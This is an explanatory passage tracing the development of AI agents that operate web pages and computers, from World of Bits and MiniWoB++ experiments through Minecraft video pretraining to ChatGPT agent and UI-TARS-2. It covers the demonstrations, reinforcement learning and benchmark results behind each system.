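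Even the mock flight page in MiniWoB has more than 1.9 billion possible variations, according to Humphreys and colleagues. Alaska Airlines' real mobile page is harder still, with more than 200 elements. A typical search there takes at least 11 actions, including choosing from lists that appear as the agent types and picking days in a calendar. Liu and colleagues estimated that a random agent had less than a 10⁻²⁰ chance of earning any reward on that form, even though it gave partial credit and their agent could click on elements directly. At a billion attempts a second, such an agent would take over 3,000 years, on average, to earn its first reward.

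### What the demonstrations contributed

Demonstrations should make early successes far more common. Suppose cloning them raises the chance of a correct action from 1 in 300 to 30%. The chance of completing a three-step task then rises from 1 in 27 million to 2.7%, which gives the agent a 94% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

The improvement shrinks as tasks get longer, though. At 30% per step, an 11-step task succeeds about once in 560,000 tries. At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in 12 tries. Cloning therefore has to make the agent fairly reliable at every step before reinforcement learning can help much on a long task. Judging by the four points that cloning added on MiniWoB, 17 hours of recordings fell far short of that. Humphreys and colleagues later collected about 6,300 hours for an enlarged version of the same benchmark.

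A network trained on so few examples tends to overfit, learning incidental details of those examples and doing badly on anything else. Two hundred demonstrations can be too few even for one small page, because each has its own names, positions and labels. If the correct button was at the lower left in most of them, the network may learn to click there.

Liu and colleagues saw overfitting in an agent they trained by cloning and then reinforcement learning, on ten demonstrations per page. On a page with many checkboxes, it tended to press Submit before ticking all the required boxes. They suggested this was because every demonstration included pressing Submit, while the boxes to tick were different each time. The agent also sometimes got stuck ticking and unticking the same box. It worked from the DOM rather than from pixels, so errors in visual perception can't explain these mistakes. The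 2017 agent had about twenty times as many demonstrations, but it also had to learn from them what the page looked like, so it could easily have had the same trouble.

The demonstrations must have helped more on the airline forms, because random search would never have found a reward there. Any success the agent had must have started with copying people.

### Flight forms and error messages

On the flight-booking forms, the agent reached 20–30% of human performance on the queries it had trained on and 16% on new ones. The new queries used the same forms and changed only the cities and dates, yet the agent's score fell by between a fifth and nearly half, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training queries.

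Liu and colleagues report that the best average reward on the Alaska form in the 2017 study was 0.57, with about 80 demonstrations. The reward gives partial credit, so this figure can sound better than it is. The instruction had two airports and two dates, so an agent that always got both airports right and both dates wrong would earn 0.5 every time without ever searching for the right flight. Liu and colleagues thought sparse rewards had kept the 2017 agent from learning successfully, even with a moderate number of demonstrations.

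Mistakes on a real form also have consequences that the small pages mostly lack. If the agent presses Search before choosing a return date, the site displays a message in red, "Please select a return date." A person can read the message, find the empty box and fill it in within a few seconds.

The agent could not use the warning message. The matching software marked only words that also appeared in the query, such as the names of the two cities, and the warning contained none of them. The network therefore received the warning only as coloured pixels, and it could not have learned to read from a few dozen recordings of people filling in a form. The recordings were also unlikely to show anyone recovering from this mistake. Reinforcement learning could have taught the agent what to do, but only if it had found the calendar by chance, picked the correct day and completed everything else correctly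 often enough to learn from the rewards.

A programmer could have added another aid for this case, such as a rule that matched the words "return date" in the warning to the name of the slot. That rule would have failed on a site whose warning read "Please complete all highlighted fields". World of Bits was meant for the open web, where each site words its messages differently, and nobody could have written such rules for all of them.

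## Experiments from 2018 to 2023 that added one ingredient at a time

World of Bits introduced a set of small web pages and an agent that could work a single control but rarely finish a task. Over the next six years, several groups tried to find out what that agent had lacked. Three of them used an enlarged set of the pages, called MiniWoB++, and added a narrower search, more demonstrations or pretraining on screenshots. A group at OpenAI tried pretraining on video of the game Minecraft. None of these studies isolates the effect of what it added, because every group also used a newer network than the one from 2017. The best evidence comes from tests in which a group removed one part of its own system and kept the rest unchanged.

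### Workflows that narrow the search

Liu and colleagues used demonstrations to limit what the agent tried, without training the network to copy them. They hoped this would make rewards easier to find and avoid the overfitting that comes from copying a few demonstrations.

Suppose a person forwards an e-mail by clicking the message from Bob, clicking "Forward", typing Alice's address and clicking "Send". For each action, the software lists looser descriptions that also fit. The first click fits "click something near the text 'Bob'" and also "click any element of this type". A workflow is a sequence with one such description per step. Some descriptions are too narrow to work on the next e-mail and others are too loose to help, so the software has to try them to find out which are useful.

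A simple exploration program picks a demonstration of the same kind of task, picks a description for each step, and then picks at random among the actions on the page that fit. When an attempt earns the reward, the program becomes more likely to choose the same descriptions again. It chooses them by step number alone, regardless of what the page looks like, so it has very little to learn and can hardly overfit. The program is too crude to do most tasks reliably, but a larger network learns from its stored successes and then from attempts of its own.

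In the earlier example of three correct clicks among 50 elements, a workflow that narrows each step to five elements raises the chance of success from one in 125,000 to (1/5)³, or one in 125.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with cloning followed by reinforcement learning. Both used the same network and ten demonstrations per task, so the differences come from how the agent used the demonstrations. The table shows success rates in percent.

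| Task | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Exploration program alone | Network trained with workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 0 | 43 | 84 |
| Tick boxes named by synonyms | 51 | 34 | 94 |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 5 | 78 | 100 |
| Carry out a request in an e-mail inbox | 43 | 3 | 99 |
| Act on every matching post in a feed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the e-mail task, the exploration program succeeded only 3% of the time, but that was enough for the network to reach 99%. On the last task, the program never succeeded, and the network learned nothing.

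The claim of a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency comes from a separate test on several of the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues gave the cloning agent 10, 100, 300 and then 1,000 demonstrations, and even with 1,000 it did worse than the workflow agent with 10. The ratio counts only demonstrations and leaves out how many attempts each agent needed. On a copy of the Alaska Airlines form from 2017, the workflow agent earned an average reward of 0.97 from a single demonstration, compared with 0.57 for the 2017 agent with about 80. It earned 0.86 on a harder version that also required the ticket type, the number of passengers and the seat class.

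However, the agent had an easier job than its predecessor. It clicked directly on page elements and typed only strings copied from the instruction, and Liu and colleagues used only the 40 of 80 public MiniWoB pages that such actions can solve. The new network also helped, since it beat the 2017 agent on most pages even when trained the old way. The method failed completely on MiniWoB's mock flight-booking page, where the exploration program produced nothing the agent could learn from.

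Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Navigate the Web*, solved that page without any human demonstrations. At first, a helper program that has the answers fills in most of the form and leaves the agent perhaps one field, then it fills in less as training goes on. The agent also earns part of the reward for each correct field, through a shaping reward that it can't exploit by repeating a loop of actions. In a variant without the helper, a program clicks at random and a second network infers which instruction the result would have satisfied, so the clicks can be used as a training example for that instruction.

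Better exploration could therefore solve even long tasks on small pages, but only if someone knows the correct final state of the form or can at least check it. In *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023) objected that the approach doesn't scale, because people have to design such workflows and graded lessons separately for each task.

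### More than two million demonstrations

Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind reused the 2017 method of mouse and keyboard control, behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning, but added more data. They paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 MiniWoB++ tasks, or about 23,000 per task. Each demonstration lasted roughly nine seconds.

The researchers threw out the failed demonstrations, about 5% of the total, and cut pauses in which the person did nothing. They then trained one network on all the tasks together. Unlike the 2017 agent, this one imitated people and practised at the same time. Each update to the network gave equal weight to copying what people did and to earning reward.

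The agent matched the average human score across the 104 tasks. The table shows how two versions of the DeepMind agent did on some of the tasks where the 2017 agent had scored at or near zero.

| Task | 2017 agent | DeepMind, cloning only | DeepMind, full training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Use a search engine | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Find a link inside a tab | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
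| Read a value from a table | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Book a flight on a mock page | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Delete a file from a command line | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.88 |

Humphreys and colleagues concluded that the main thing missing in 2017 was enough human data. Their test of data size supports this. With a thousandth of the recordings, or about six hours, the agent quickly overfitted and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Its score kept rising as they added data, up to the full set.

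But the demonstrations did little without reinforcement learning. An agent that only cloned the full set of demonstrations could not log in or book a flight. On the 56 tasks that Furuta and colleagues used for their comparison, it succeeded 32.0% of the time, against 93.5% after full training. Reinforcement learning alone also did much worse than the combination, probably because cloning brought the agent close enough to success for reinforcement learning to improve it further. A cloned agent that books the right flight once in 500 tries would still appear in the table as 0.00, but it would earn regular rewards for reinforcement learning to use, which random clicking could not.

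Even with all that data, the agent never learned to read the screen well and still depended on the DOM. It also failed on two tasks. One was using a command line, which Humphreys and colleagues could not explain because the agent managed other typing tasks. The other was a memory game in which buttons light up in sequence. The agent looked at the screen only about twice a second and often missed a light.

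With the same amount of practice per task, the agent trained on all 104 tasks scored much higher than separate agents trained on one task each, so experience with some pages helped on others. This result bears directly on what OpenAI had hoped to see in Universe, but Humphreys and colleagues ran each version of the experiment only once and did not test the agent on tasks it had never practised.

The recordings came to about 60 hours per task. In *Synapse*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered this approach hard to extend to new tasks. Humphreys and colleagues had pointed out that data is a one-time cost, and that experiments with cleverer algorithms can easily cost more. That is a fair answer for a fixed benchmark, but it's less convincing for the web, where a new task may come up only once.

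### Learning to read screenshots first

*From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) addressed the DeepMind agent's remaining weakness. Its agent, Pix2Act, received only a picture of the screen, with the instruction drawn at the top, and produced mouse and keyboard actions.

It started from Pix2Struct, a model with 282 million parameters that had been pretrained to turn partly hidden screenshots of web pages into simplified HTML, the code that describes a page's text and layout. To do this well, the model must read the words, recognise buttons and boxes, and predict what the hidden parts contain. This training needs no demonstrations or rewards, because every web page comes with its own code.

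Shaw and colleagues then trained their pretrained network to imitate DeepMind's demonstrations, about 1.3 million of which covered the 59 tasks that their software could handle. To see how much the pretraining helped, they also trained the same network from random starting values. The maximum score is 100.

| Test after cloning | With screenshot pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 59 MiniWoB++ tasks | 66.5 | 17.1 |
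| Nine tasks, included in training | 65.5 | 11.0 |
| The same nine tasks, left out of training | 28.3 | 7.6 |
| WebShop | 46.7 | 1.1 |

Pretraining nearly quadrupled the score on the 59 tasks. DeepMind's agent, which had the DOM as well as the pixels, scored only 38.7 on the same tasks after cloning alone. Teaching a model to read beforehand apparently helped more than giving it the text through the DOM.

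For the practice stage, Shaw and colleagues used tree search in place of the usual reinforcement learning. The software tries out an action, looks at what follows, and then resets the page and tries something else. At each screen s, it explores the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s, a)).

Here Q is the average reward the action has led to so far, p is the probability the network gives the action, N is the number of visits to the screen, and n is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for actions that have a high probability and have seldom been tried, so the search tries those early and moves on if they lead to low rewards.

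With this search, the cloned network's score rose from 66.5 to 91.7. Shaw and colleagues then trained the network on the successful attempts so that it would choose well without searching. After two rounds and 826,000 attempts, it scored 96.2 unaided. The people who had recorded the demonstrations averaged 94.3 on these tasks, and DeepMind's agent averaged 96.3 with access to the DOM.

Pix2Act beat people on a set of 59 tasks that suited it better than the full benchmark. Shaw and colleagues chose the tasks by whether their software could handle them, not by the agent's scores, but this excluded pages that need scrolling, many that need copied text, and several with moving parts. Among the excluded tasks were booking a flight, logging in, searching an inbox and using a search engine. They also tested the network without pretraining only after cloning, so we don't know how much tree search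 might have helped it.

WebShop is closer to real use. In a simulated shop with more than a million products from Amazon, the agent has to find and buy an item that fits a person's written request. Pix2Act scored 46.7, the first result from pixels alone. But the score gives partial credit for products that resemble the right one. According to Furuta and colleagues, a simple rule-based program scores 45.6 but buys a fully correct product only 9.6% of the time. Their own agent, which read the page's code and used ready-made shopping commands, scored 67.5 and bought the correct product in 45.0% of attempts.

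Shaw and colleagues attributed the gap partly to those commands and direct access to the text, and partly to the other agent's larger language model. They also had only 1,012 demonstrations to train on. They did not try reinforcement learning on WebShop because earlier work had found it helped much less there than on MiniWoB++, which can generate endless new task variations and score each one.

### Labelling 70,000 hours of Minecraft

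The internet has a huge number of videos of people using computers, but the videos don't record which keys were pressed, so an agent can't clone the actions directly. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI found a way round this in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They worked in Minecraft, an open-ended building game, and described the result as a step towards general computer-using agents. Their agent played with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second and had no language model.

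The researchers first paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a labelling model to identify the player's action at each moment of a video. On recordings it had not seen, the model got 90.6% of key presses right and tracked mouse movements closely.

Labelling is much easier than playing because the labelling model can look ahead. Imagine a player standing in front of a chest. Nobody can be sure from the picture whether the player will open the chest or walk away. But if the next picture shows the chest open, the player must have pressed the button that opens it. In symbols, the labelling model estimates

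p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T),

the probability of action a at time t given every picture o in the clip, up to its end at T. An agent has only the pictures up to the present, so it has to learn

π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t).

To predict a player's next action well, a cloned agent must have some idea of what the player wants. Baker and colleagues found that the labelling model needed about a hundred times less data than an agent cloned from the same recordings. They later found that 100 hours of recordings were enough to train a useful labelling model.

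Next they collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web and filtered out those with logos, faces or other game modes, which left 70,000 hours. The labelling model then filled in the missing actions. Finally, they cloned the labelled behaviour by training a network of half a billion parameters to predict the actions, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors. Recording that many hours with paid players would have cost millions of dollars.

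The cloned agent could fell trees, swim, hunt and build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player nearly a thousand actions. But it rarely built one, averaging 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

Baker and colleagues then gave agents ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. They compared reinforcement learning from three starting points.

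| Starting point | Reward reached | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Almost none | A few sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Network pretrained on video | About 13 | Iron ore and a furnace, but no smelted iron |
| The same, then cloned on videos of the early game | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |

The random network failed at the first step, breaking off a log, which takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks at random half the time will do that about once in 10¹⁸ tries. The best pretrained agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same goal. People were better at the last step, making the diamond pickaxe in 12% of their attempts.

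While the agent practised chopping wood, it could also forget skills it had learned from video but did not need yet, such as making a wooden pickaxe. Baker and colleagues prevented this by penalising the agent for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 attempts and never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

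This is the cleanest of the comparisons, since the agents played the same game for the same rewards but had different starting points. The setup was still easier for them than an ordinary computer task would be. The agents earned a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe, so they could start learning before they completed the whole sequence. Training ran for about 14 billion frames, or 22 years of play at normal speed, which is possible in a game that anyone can copy and restart.

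The agent also couldn't take instructions, because it had learned only what players tend to do next. Baker and colleagues tried adding the words spoken in the videos, but this made the agent only weakly steerable. OpenAI still thought the results were promising for computer use, and the company Standard Intelligence later trained a computer-control agent on video.

### A starting point that sometimes succeeds

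In all of these experiments, reinforcement learning worked once the agent could succeed occasionally. Workflows made this possible by ruling out hopeless actions, and cloning and pretraining by making sensible actions more likely. This agrees with the earlier calculation about sparse rewards.

The experiments also show that no single ingredient was necessary on small pages. DeepMind's agent reached the human average without pretraining, Gur and colleagues' agent booked flights without human demonstrations, and the Minecraft agent learned long sequences of actions without a language model. So none of these experiments shows that the ingredient it added was the one missing ingredient.

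Pretraining helped Pix2Act with unfamiliar tasks, an advantage that the other methods lacked or at least were never shown to have. In the test on nine such tasks, it scored 28.3 with pretraining and 7.6 without. A score of 28.3 is poor, but it suggested that an agent might handle a page it had never practised on.

### How MiniWoB++ ran out

By the end of 2023, MiniWoB++ was close to saturation. Furuta and colleagues put together these success rates on 56 of its tasks.

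| Agent | Examples used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, workflows | Over 12,000, plus practice | 64.6% |
| DeepMind, full training | 2.4 million, plus practice | 93.5% |
| People | | 93.5% |
| Furuta and colleagues | 401,000, no practice | 94.2% |
| Synapse | About 100, no training | 98.5% |

The last two agents used language models. Furuta and colleagues trained theirs to imitate successful attempts by earlier language-model agents, so they needed no new human recordings. A smaller version of their agent succeeded 61.1% of the time after imitating 2,800 attempts, nearly twice the rate of DeepMind's agent after imitating 2.4 million demonstrations. The comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because the newer agent picked elements from a list and didn't have to steer a mouse.

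Zheng and colleagues trained no model for Synapse. Their software strips a page down to the relevant parts, looks up a few stored examples of similar tasks, and gives both to GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, which continues the pattern. With examples from 48 tasks, it succeeded 99.2% of the time on a set of 64 tasks that included the flight-booking page.

Scores this high made it hard to tell good agents from better ones. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that an openly available model with 27 billion parameters scored near the maximum on many of the tasks before any training on them. But when it worked from a text description of the page, it succeeded on only 6 of 25 attempts at acting on every matching post in a feed, and on 8 of 25 at finding a link in collapsed sections. DeepMind's agent had scored 0.75 and 0.98 on those two tasks after practising them, so a general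 model with a high average can still do surprisingly badly on some tasks.

### Why ordinary websites were still too hard

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared the small pages of MiniWoB++ with real websites. It collected 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites, along with recordings of people doing them. On average, the real pages had 1,135 elements and the tasks took 7.3 actions, compared with 28 elements and 3.6 actions in MiniWoB++.

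These differences compound. An agent that picks elements at random, and needs one particular element at each step, would finish about one time in 160,000 with the MiniWoB++ averages and one in 2 × 10²² with the averages for real sites. Even an agent that knows roughly what to do must choose among 40 times as many elements at each step on real sites.

The instructions were also harder to follow. In many earlier datasets, they specified what to type and which button to click. Deng and colleagues gave the agent goals, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, and left it to work out the steps.

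Mind2Web tested language models on recorded copies of web pages. At each step, the agent had to name the element the person had used and what to do with it. In the easiest setting, with new tasks on familiar websites, one of the best agents got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks. No agent in any setting completed more than 7.1% of tasks, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, completed 2.0%. The test was somewhat harsh, because an agent that found a different but valid route would have failed.

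One problem was that the code of a real page was too long for the main model, so a smaller model first picked out 50 promising elements. Zheng and colleagues report that the right element was among these 50 in 86% of cases. If the misses were independent, the filter would keep the right element at every step of an average 7.3-step task only about a third of the time, before counting any mistakes by the main model.

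Synapse shows the gap most clearly, since its developers tested it on both benchmarks. With GPT-3.5, it got roughly 27% of steps right on Mind2Web, a 56% relative improvement over Deng and colleagues' method, which got under 20% right. Much the same system, with the same language model, had almost perfect scores on MiniWoB++.

Agents that did well on the small pages had also adapted to how those pages were coded. When Furuta and colleagues added irrelevant code to the top of each page, their agent's success rate fell from 94.2% to 71.8%. When they instead attached position data to every element, it fell to 62.6%. Companies make similar changes to ordinary websites whenever they update them.

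The skills that MiniWoB++ tests are also not enough on their own to finish a full task. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 realistic websites that record which skill an agent fails at. They trained a small model on about 3,100 examples of single interactions, such as setting a filter or dragging a slider. Its success at single interactions on unfamiliar sites rose by 25 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over directly to full tasks. Success on full tasks rose by 19 points once they added a planner, which splits a task into steps of the kind the model had practised. MiniWoB++ tasks require little of this planning because the page and the instruction already set out most of the steps.

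The methods that had worked so well on the small pages were also hard to use elsewhere. Reinforcement learning and tree search needed a checker to score every attempt, and tree search also needed a way to reset the page, but a real website offers neither. Mistakes on real websites have consequences, too. Furuta and colleagues mention accounts that lock after a wrong password and e-mails sent to the wrong person. Developers can't let an agent make millions of such mistakes, or record 60 hours of demonstrations for every task on every site. An agent for the open web would have to do most of its work on pages it had never practised on, and the best evidence for that ability in the experiments on small pages was Pix2Act's score of 28.3.

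## How Operator and ChatGPT agent were built on language models

A language model is trained on many descriptions of websites, forms and programs, so it may be able to work out roughly what to do on a page it was never trained to use. Developers took several years to turn that ability into an agent that could work with a screen, mouse and keyboard. Early attempts avoided the screen and gave the model something easier to handle.

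OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of the language model GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web as plain text. It could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations. OpenAI trained it on recordings of people using the same text browser and on people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. But it couldn't see images or fill in forms, so it couldn't do tasks such as booking a flight.

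Adept, a start-up founded by former Google and OpenAI researchers, came closer in 2022 with ACT-1. The model worked through a browser extension, which gave it a processed version of the page and let it click, type and scroll. Adept showed it searching for houses and entering sales records from one-sentence requests, but published no success rates, so it's hard to say how often ACT-1 worked. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant focusing heavily on raising money for its models.

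Even the strongest general models of 2024 couldn't use a screen reliably. *AgentStudio* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested several on 205 everyday computer tasks. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, completed all the tasks that needed only typed commands, but only 4.4% of those in office programs and none of those in an image editor. People completed 51.1% and 54.6%, respectively. The models often recognised the right button but gave the wrong coordinates for it, especially on high-resolution screens, and these errors added up over long tasks.

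### From computer use to ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released "computer use" as a public test in October 2024. Its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet took screenshots as input and produced mouse and keyboard actions. Anthropic had trained the model to count pixels so that it could place the cursor accurately. The company reported that training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, carried over quickly to others.

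OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which could shop and fill in forms in a browser. Two weeks later it released Deep Research, an agent that read large numbers of web pages and wrote reports. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Casey Chu, Isa Fulford and Edward Sun of OpenAI explained why the company combined the two. Operator was poor at reading long articles, and Deep Research struggled with interactive pages. A colleague who looked at what people asked Operator to do found that many requests needed both skills, such as researching a trip and then booking it.

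The result was ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025. It has a text browser, a visual browser and a terminal for typed commands, all on one virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a server), so files the agent downloads in the browser are available in the terminal. Chu said the computer-use part had the codename "World of Bits 2" and traced the project back to about 2017. The research teams had about six to eight people on computer use and three or four on Deep Research for most of its history.

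ChatGPT agent can do more than the computer-control agents of 2017 partly because it also has tools that don't work through the screen. In ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the company's agent correctly answered 29.6% of a set of very hard research questions in English when it had such extra tools, compared with 7.0% when it had only the screen, mouse and keyboard.

Some old difficulties remained. Fulford said that "date picking is just the hardest task", and Chu agreed that it still needed work.

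### A model that can already read a screen

OpenAI has described its training methods only in outline, but several Chinese companies have published much more detail about theirs. Although their methods differ, most of these companies start with a model pretrained on text and images, train it on examples of operating software, and then train it further with reinforcement learning.

ByteDance built UI-TARS-2 on its general model Seed 1.6. A network with 532 million parameters converts each screenshot into a form the language model can process together with the instruction. The language model has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Pix2Act, the agent pretrained on screenshots in 2023, had 282 million parameters.

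The choice of starting model makes a large difference. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on a corrected version of OSWorld for two generations of Alibaba's general models, without the paper's own agent training. A 72-billion-parameter model from the older generation scored 8.8%, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the newer generation scored 41.0%. Pretraining alone may not explain the difference, because developers now often include examples of computer use in the later training of general models.

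ByteDance next gave its model more material about computers, including tutorials, instructional videos and recordings of people at work. The company soon ran short of public material, particularly for Chinese-language programs. Much of what it found showed what people did but not why, so models trained on it copied the actions without learning the reasons.

To fill this gap, ByteDance installed recording software on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Software transcribed the speech, a language model cleaned it up, and the system matched each thought to its action. ByteDance had first tried adding explanations to finished recordings, but the annotators could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking. It recruited beginners as well as experts, because beginners explore, make mistakes and look things up. Their recordings supply some of the examples of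 recovery that earlier datasets lacked.

This stage also improves grounding, because the training examples repeatedly show which spot on the screen a person clicked and why. Even strong agents still make some errors. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) says its agent sometimes clicked an icon that resembled the right one or picked the wrong item from a sorted list. Alibaba added a separate round of reinforcement learning on single actions to correct these errors.

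An agent can also improve without better grounding. Xue and colleagues trained the newer Alibaba model and raised its task success rate from 41.0% to 56.7%, but its score for finding items in screenshots of professional software fell from 57.1% to 49.8%. They blamed the fall on general training data that didn't suit the model. The higher success rate must therefore have come from something other than more accurate clicking, such as planning or recovering from mistakes.

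### Reasoning before each action

On the airline form from World of Bits, whose error message the 2017 agent couldn't read, a modern agent might first write that the message asks for a return date, that the return box is empty, and that it should open the calendar. In symbols, the model of Xue and colleagues produces reasoning z and an action a at step t with probability

π(z_t, a_t | h_t, o_t) = π(z_t | h_t, o_t) · π(a_t | z_t, h_t, o_t),

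where o is the current screenshot and h is the instruction and everything the agent has done so far. The second factor shows that the action depends on the reasoning the agent has just written. To save memory, the agent keeps only the five latest screenshots and remembers earlier steps as text.

Xue and colleagues taught this pattern with only about 1,000 high-quality recordings. Their examples begin by restating the goal, describe the important parts of the screen, and check the result before declaring the task finished. A language model wrote the reasoning afterwards, for actions already known to be correct. ByteDance's annotators had found it nearly impossible to reconstruct their own reasoning, but a language model only has to produce a plausible reason for each action.

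DeepMind's 2022 agent would have needed far more than a thousand recordings, because it also had to learn how to read from its demonstrations. The newer model can already read, so it needs the recordings mainly to learn how to present its reasoning and actions.

Models can also produce the demonstrations. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,578 by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its tasks and keeping the successful attempts.

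ByteDance still used people to correct its agent while it worked. The agent proposed an action and its reasoning, and an annotator accepted the proposal or replaced it with a better one. This is close to the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2010 for the compounding errors of behavioural cloning.

Longer reasoning isn't always better. During reinforcement learning, UI-TARS-2 wrote less reasoning before each action on ordinary web tasks, even as its rewards rose. ByteDance suggests that the agent no longer needed to reason once it could predict the right click. In games, its reasoning grew longer when it reached a harder level and shortened as it mastered that level.

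### Practice on thousands of virtual machines

The agent then practises on tasks by itself. Sun said that OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT agent for completing difficult tasks correctly and efficiently, using the same technique as for o1, an earlier reasoning model. Nobody told the agent which tool to use at each point. Chu compared the process to giving the model all the tools and locking it in a room to experiment.

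This takes many virtual machines. Sun spoke of "hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at the same time", while Chu said "thousands of VMs, maybe". They may have been counting different things. ByteDance used several thousand virtual machines, and Alibaba ran up to 10,000 environments at once.

Running so many desktops used to be expensive. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 128 virtual desktops cost about $300 a day with a server each, but only about $30 with 64 to a server. The desktops can share processors because they are rarely all busy at once, and the extra memory they need is comparatively cheap. Each desktop also needs a 24-gigabyte disk, but letting the desktops share the parts they had not changed reduced the space by 88%. At the paper's lowest rate of $0.23 per desktop per day, hosting a thousand desktops costs $230 a day, excluding the processors that run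 and train the model.

Virtual desktops also fail often. Qin and colleagues' software retries a failed action up to ten times by default and moves the task to another desktop if the retries fail, so one crash doesn't hold up the training. Chu and Sun mentioned similar problems at OpenAI, where websites went down during training and some training runs failed altogether.

ByteDance went further with browser games, which had given OpenAI so much trouble in Universe. It replaced the browser's timing functions so that it could pause or speed up a game, and it read scores directly from the game's running code. These changes removed Universe's main faults, but they required access to the games' code. After reinforcement learning, ByteDance's agent averaged 59.8% of the human score on 15 such games.

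This table shows how much reinforcement learning improved two groups' agents. Game scores are relative to human performance, and the other numbers are success rates in percent. For CUA-Gym, "before" means the general model before any of the group's training.

| Agent | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | OSWorld, desktop tasks | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| UI-TARS-2 | AndroidWorld, phone tasks | 64.6 | 73.3 |
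| UI-TARS-2 | Online-Mind2Web, live websites | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| UI-TARS-2 | 15 browser games | 44.3 | 59.8 |
| CUA-Gym, smaller model | OSWorld, corrected version | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| CUA-Gym, larger model | OSWorld, corrected version | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| CUA-Gym, smaller model | WebArena, copies of websites | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| CUA-Gym, larger model | WebArena, copies of websites | 54.0 | 56.0 |

Most of ByteDance's practice tasks outside games took place in a browser, yet the agent also improved on desktops and phones. OpenAI had hoped for this kind of transfer in Universe but never found it. The table probably understates the total effect of reinforcement learning on UI-TARS-2, because the "before" version had already learned from earlier rounds of practice. ByteDance repeated the whole process several times and added good attempts from each round to the demonstrations for the next.

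In CUA-Gym, training on demonstrations seems not to have improved the smaller model's score, which was about 53% afterward, slightly lower than before. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.1%. Wang and colleagues also trained this model on sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 practice tasks, and the largest set gave the best results. They ran their largest experiments only once each, so small differences may be due to chance.

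Wang and colleagues tested the value of variety separately, by training the smaller model on successful attempts by Claude. With 3,000 attempts, using 80 applications instead of 10 gave a modest improvement. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the 80 applications gave a substantially larger one. They concluded that more attempts can't make up for a lack of variety, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they never tried 6,000 attempts on the 10 applications.

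### Why occasional success is enough

Chu said that before reinforcement learning can help, "the model has to be good enough to have a basic completion of tasks". (The Decoder attributes this remark to Fulford, but the transcript attributes it to Chu.) His team had spent two or perhaps three years getting the model to that point, mainly by improving its ability to reason about a page and understand its contents.

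The training method of Wang and colleagues shows why this matters. The agent tries the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward for the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. The algorithm makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the agent learns nothing from the group.

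Take an agent that completes a task 12% of the time. By the formula used earlier for World of Bits, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is

1 − (1 − 0.12)⁸ ≈ 0.64.

About two in three groups contain a success to learn from, but fewer than one in a hundred do when the success rate is one in a thousand.

Even a 12% success rate is hard to achieve on a long task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes tasks of 50 to 200 steps with a reward only at the end. If any mistake ruined a 50-step task, an agent would need about 96% accuracy on each step to succeed 12% of the time. Real tasks allow some mistakes, so the required accuracy is lower.

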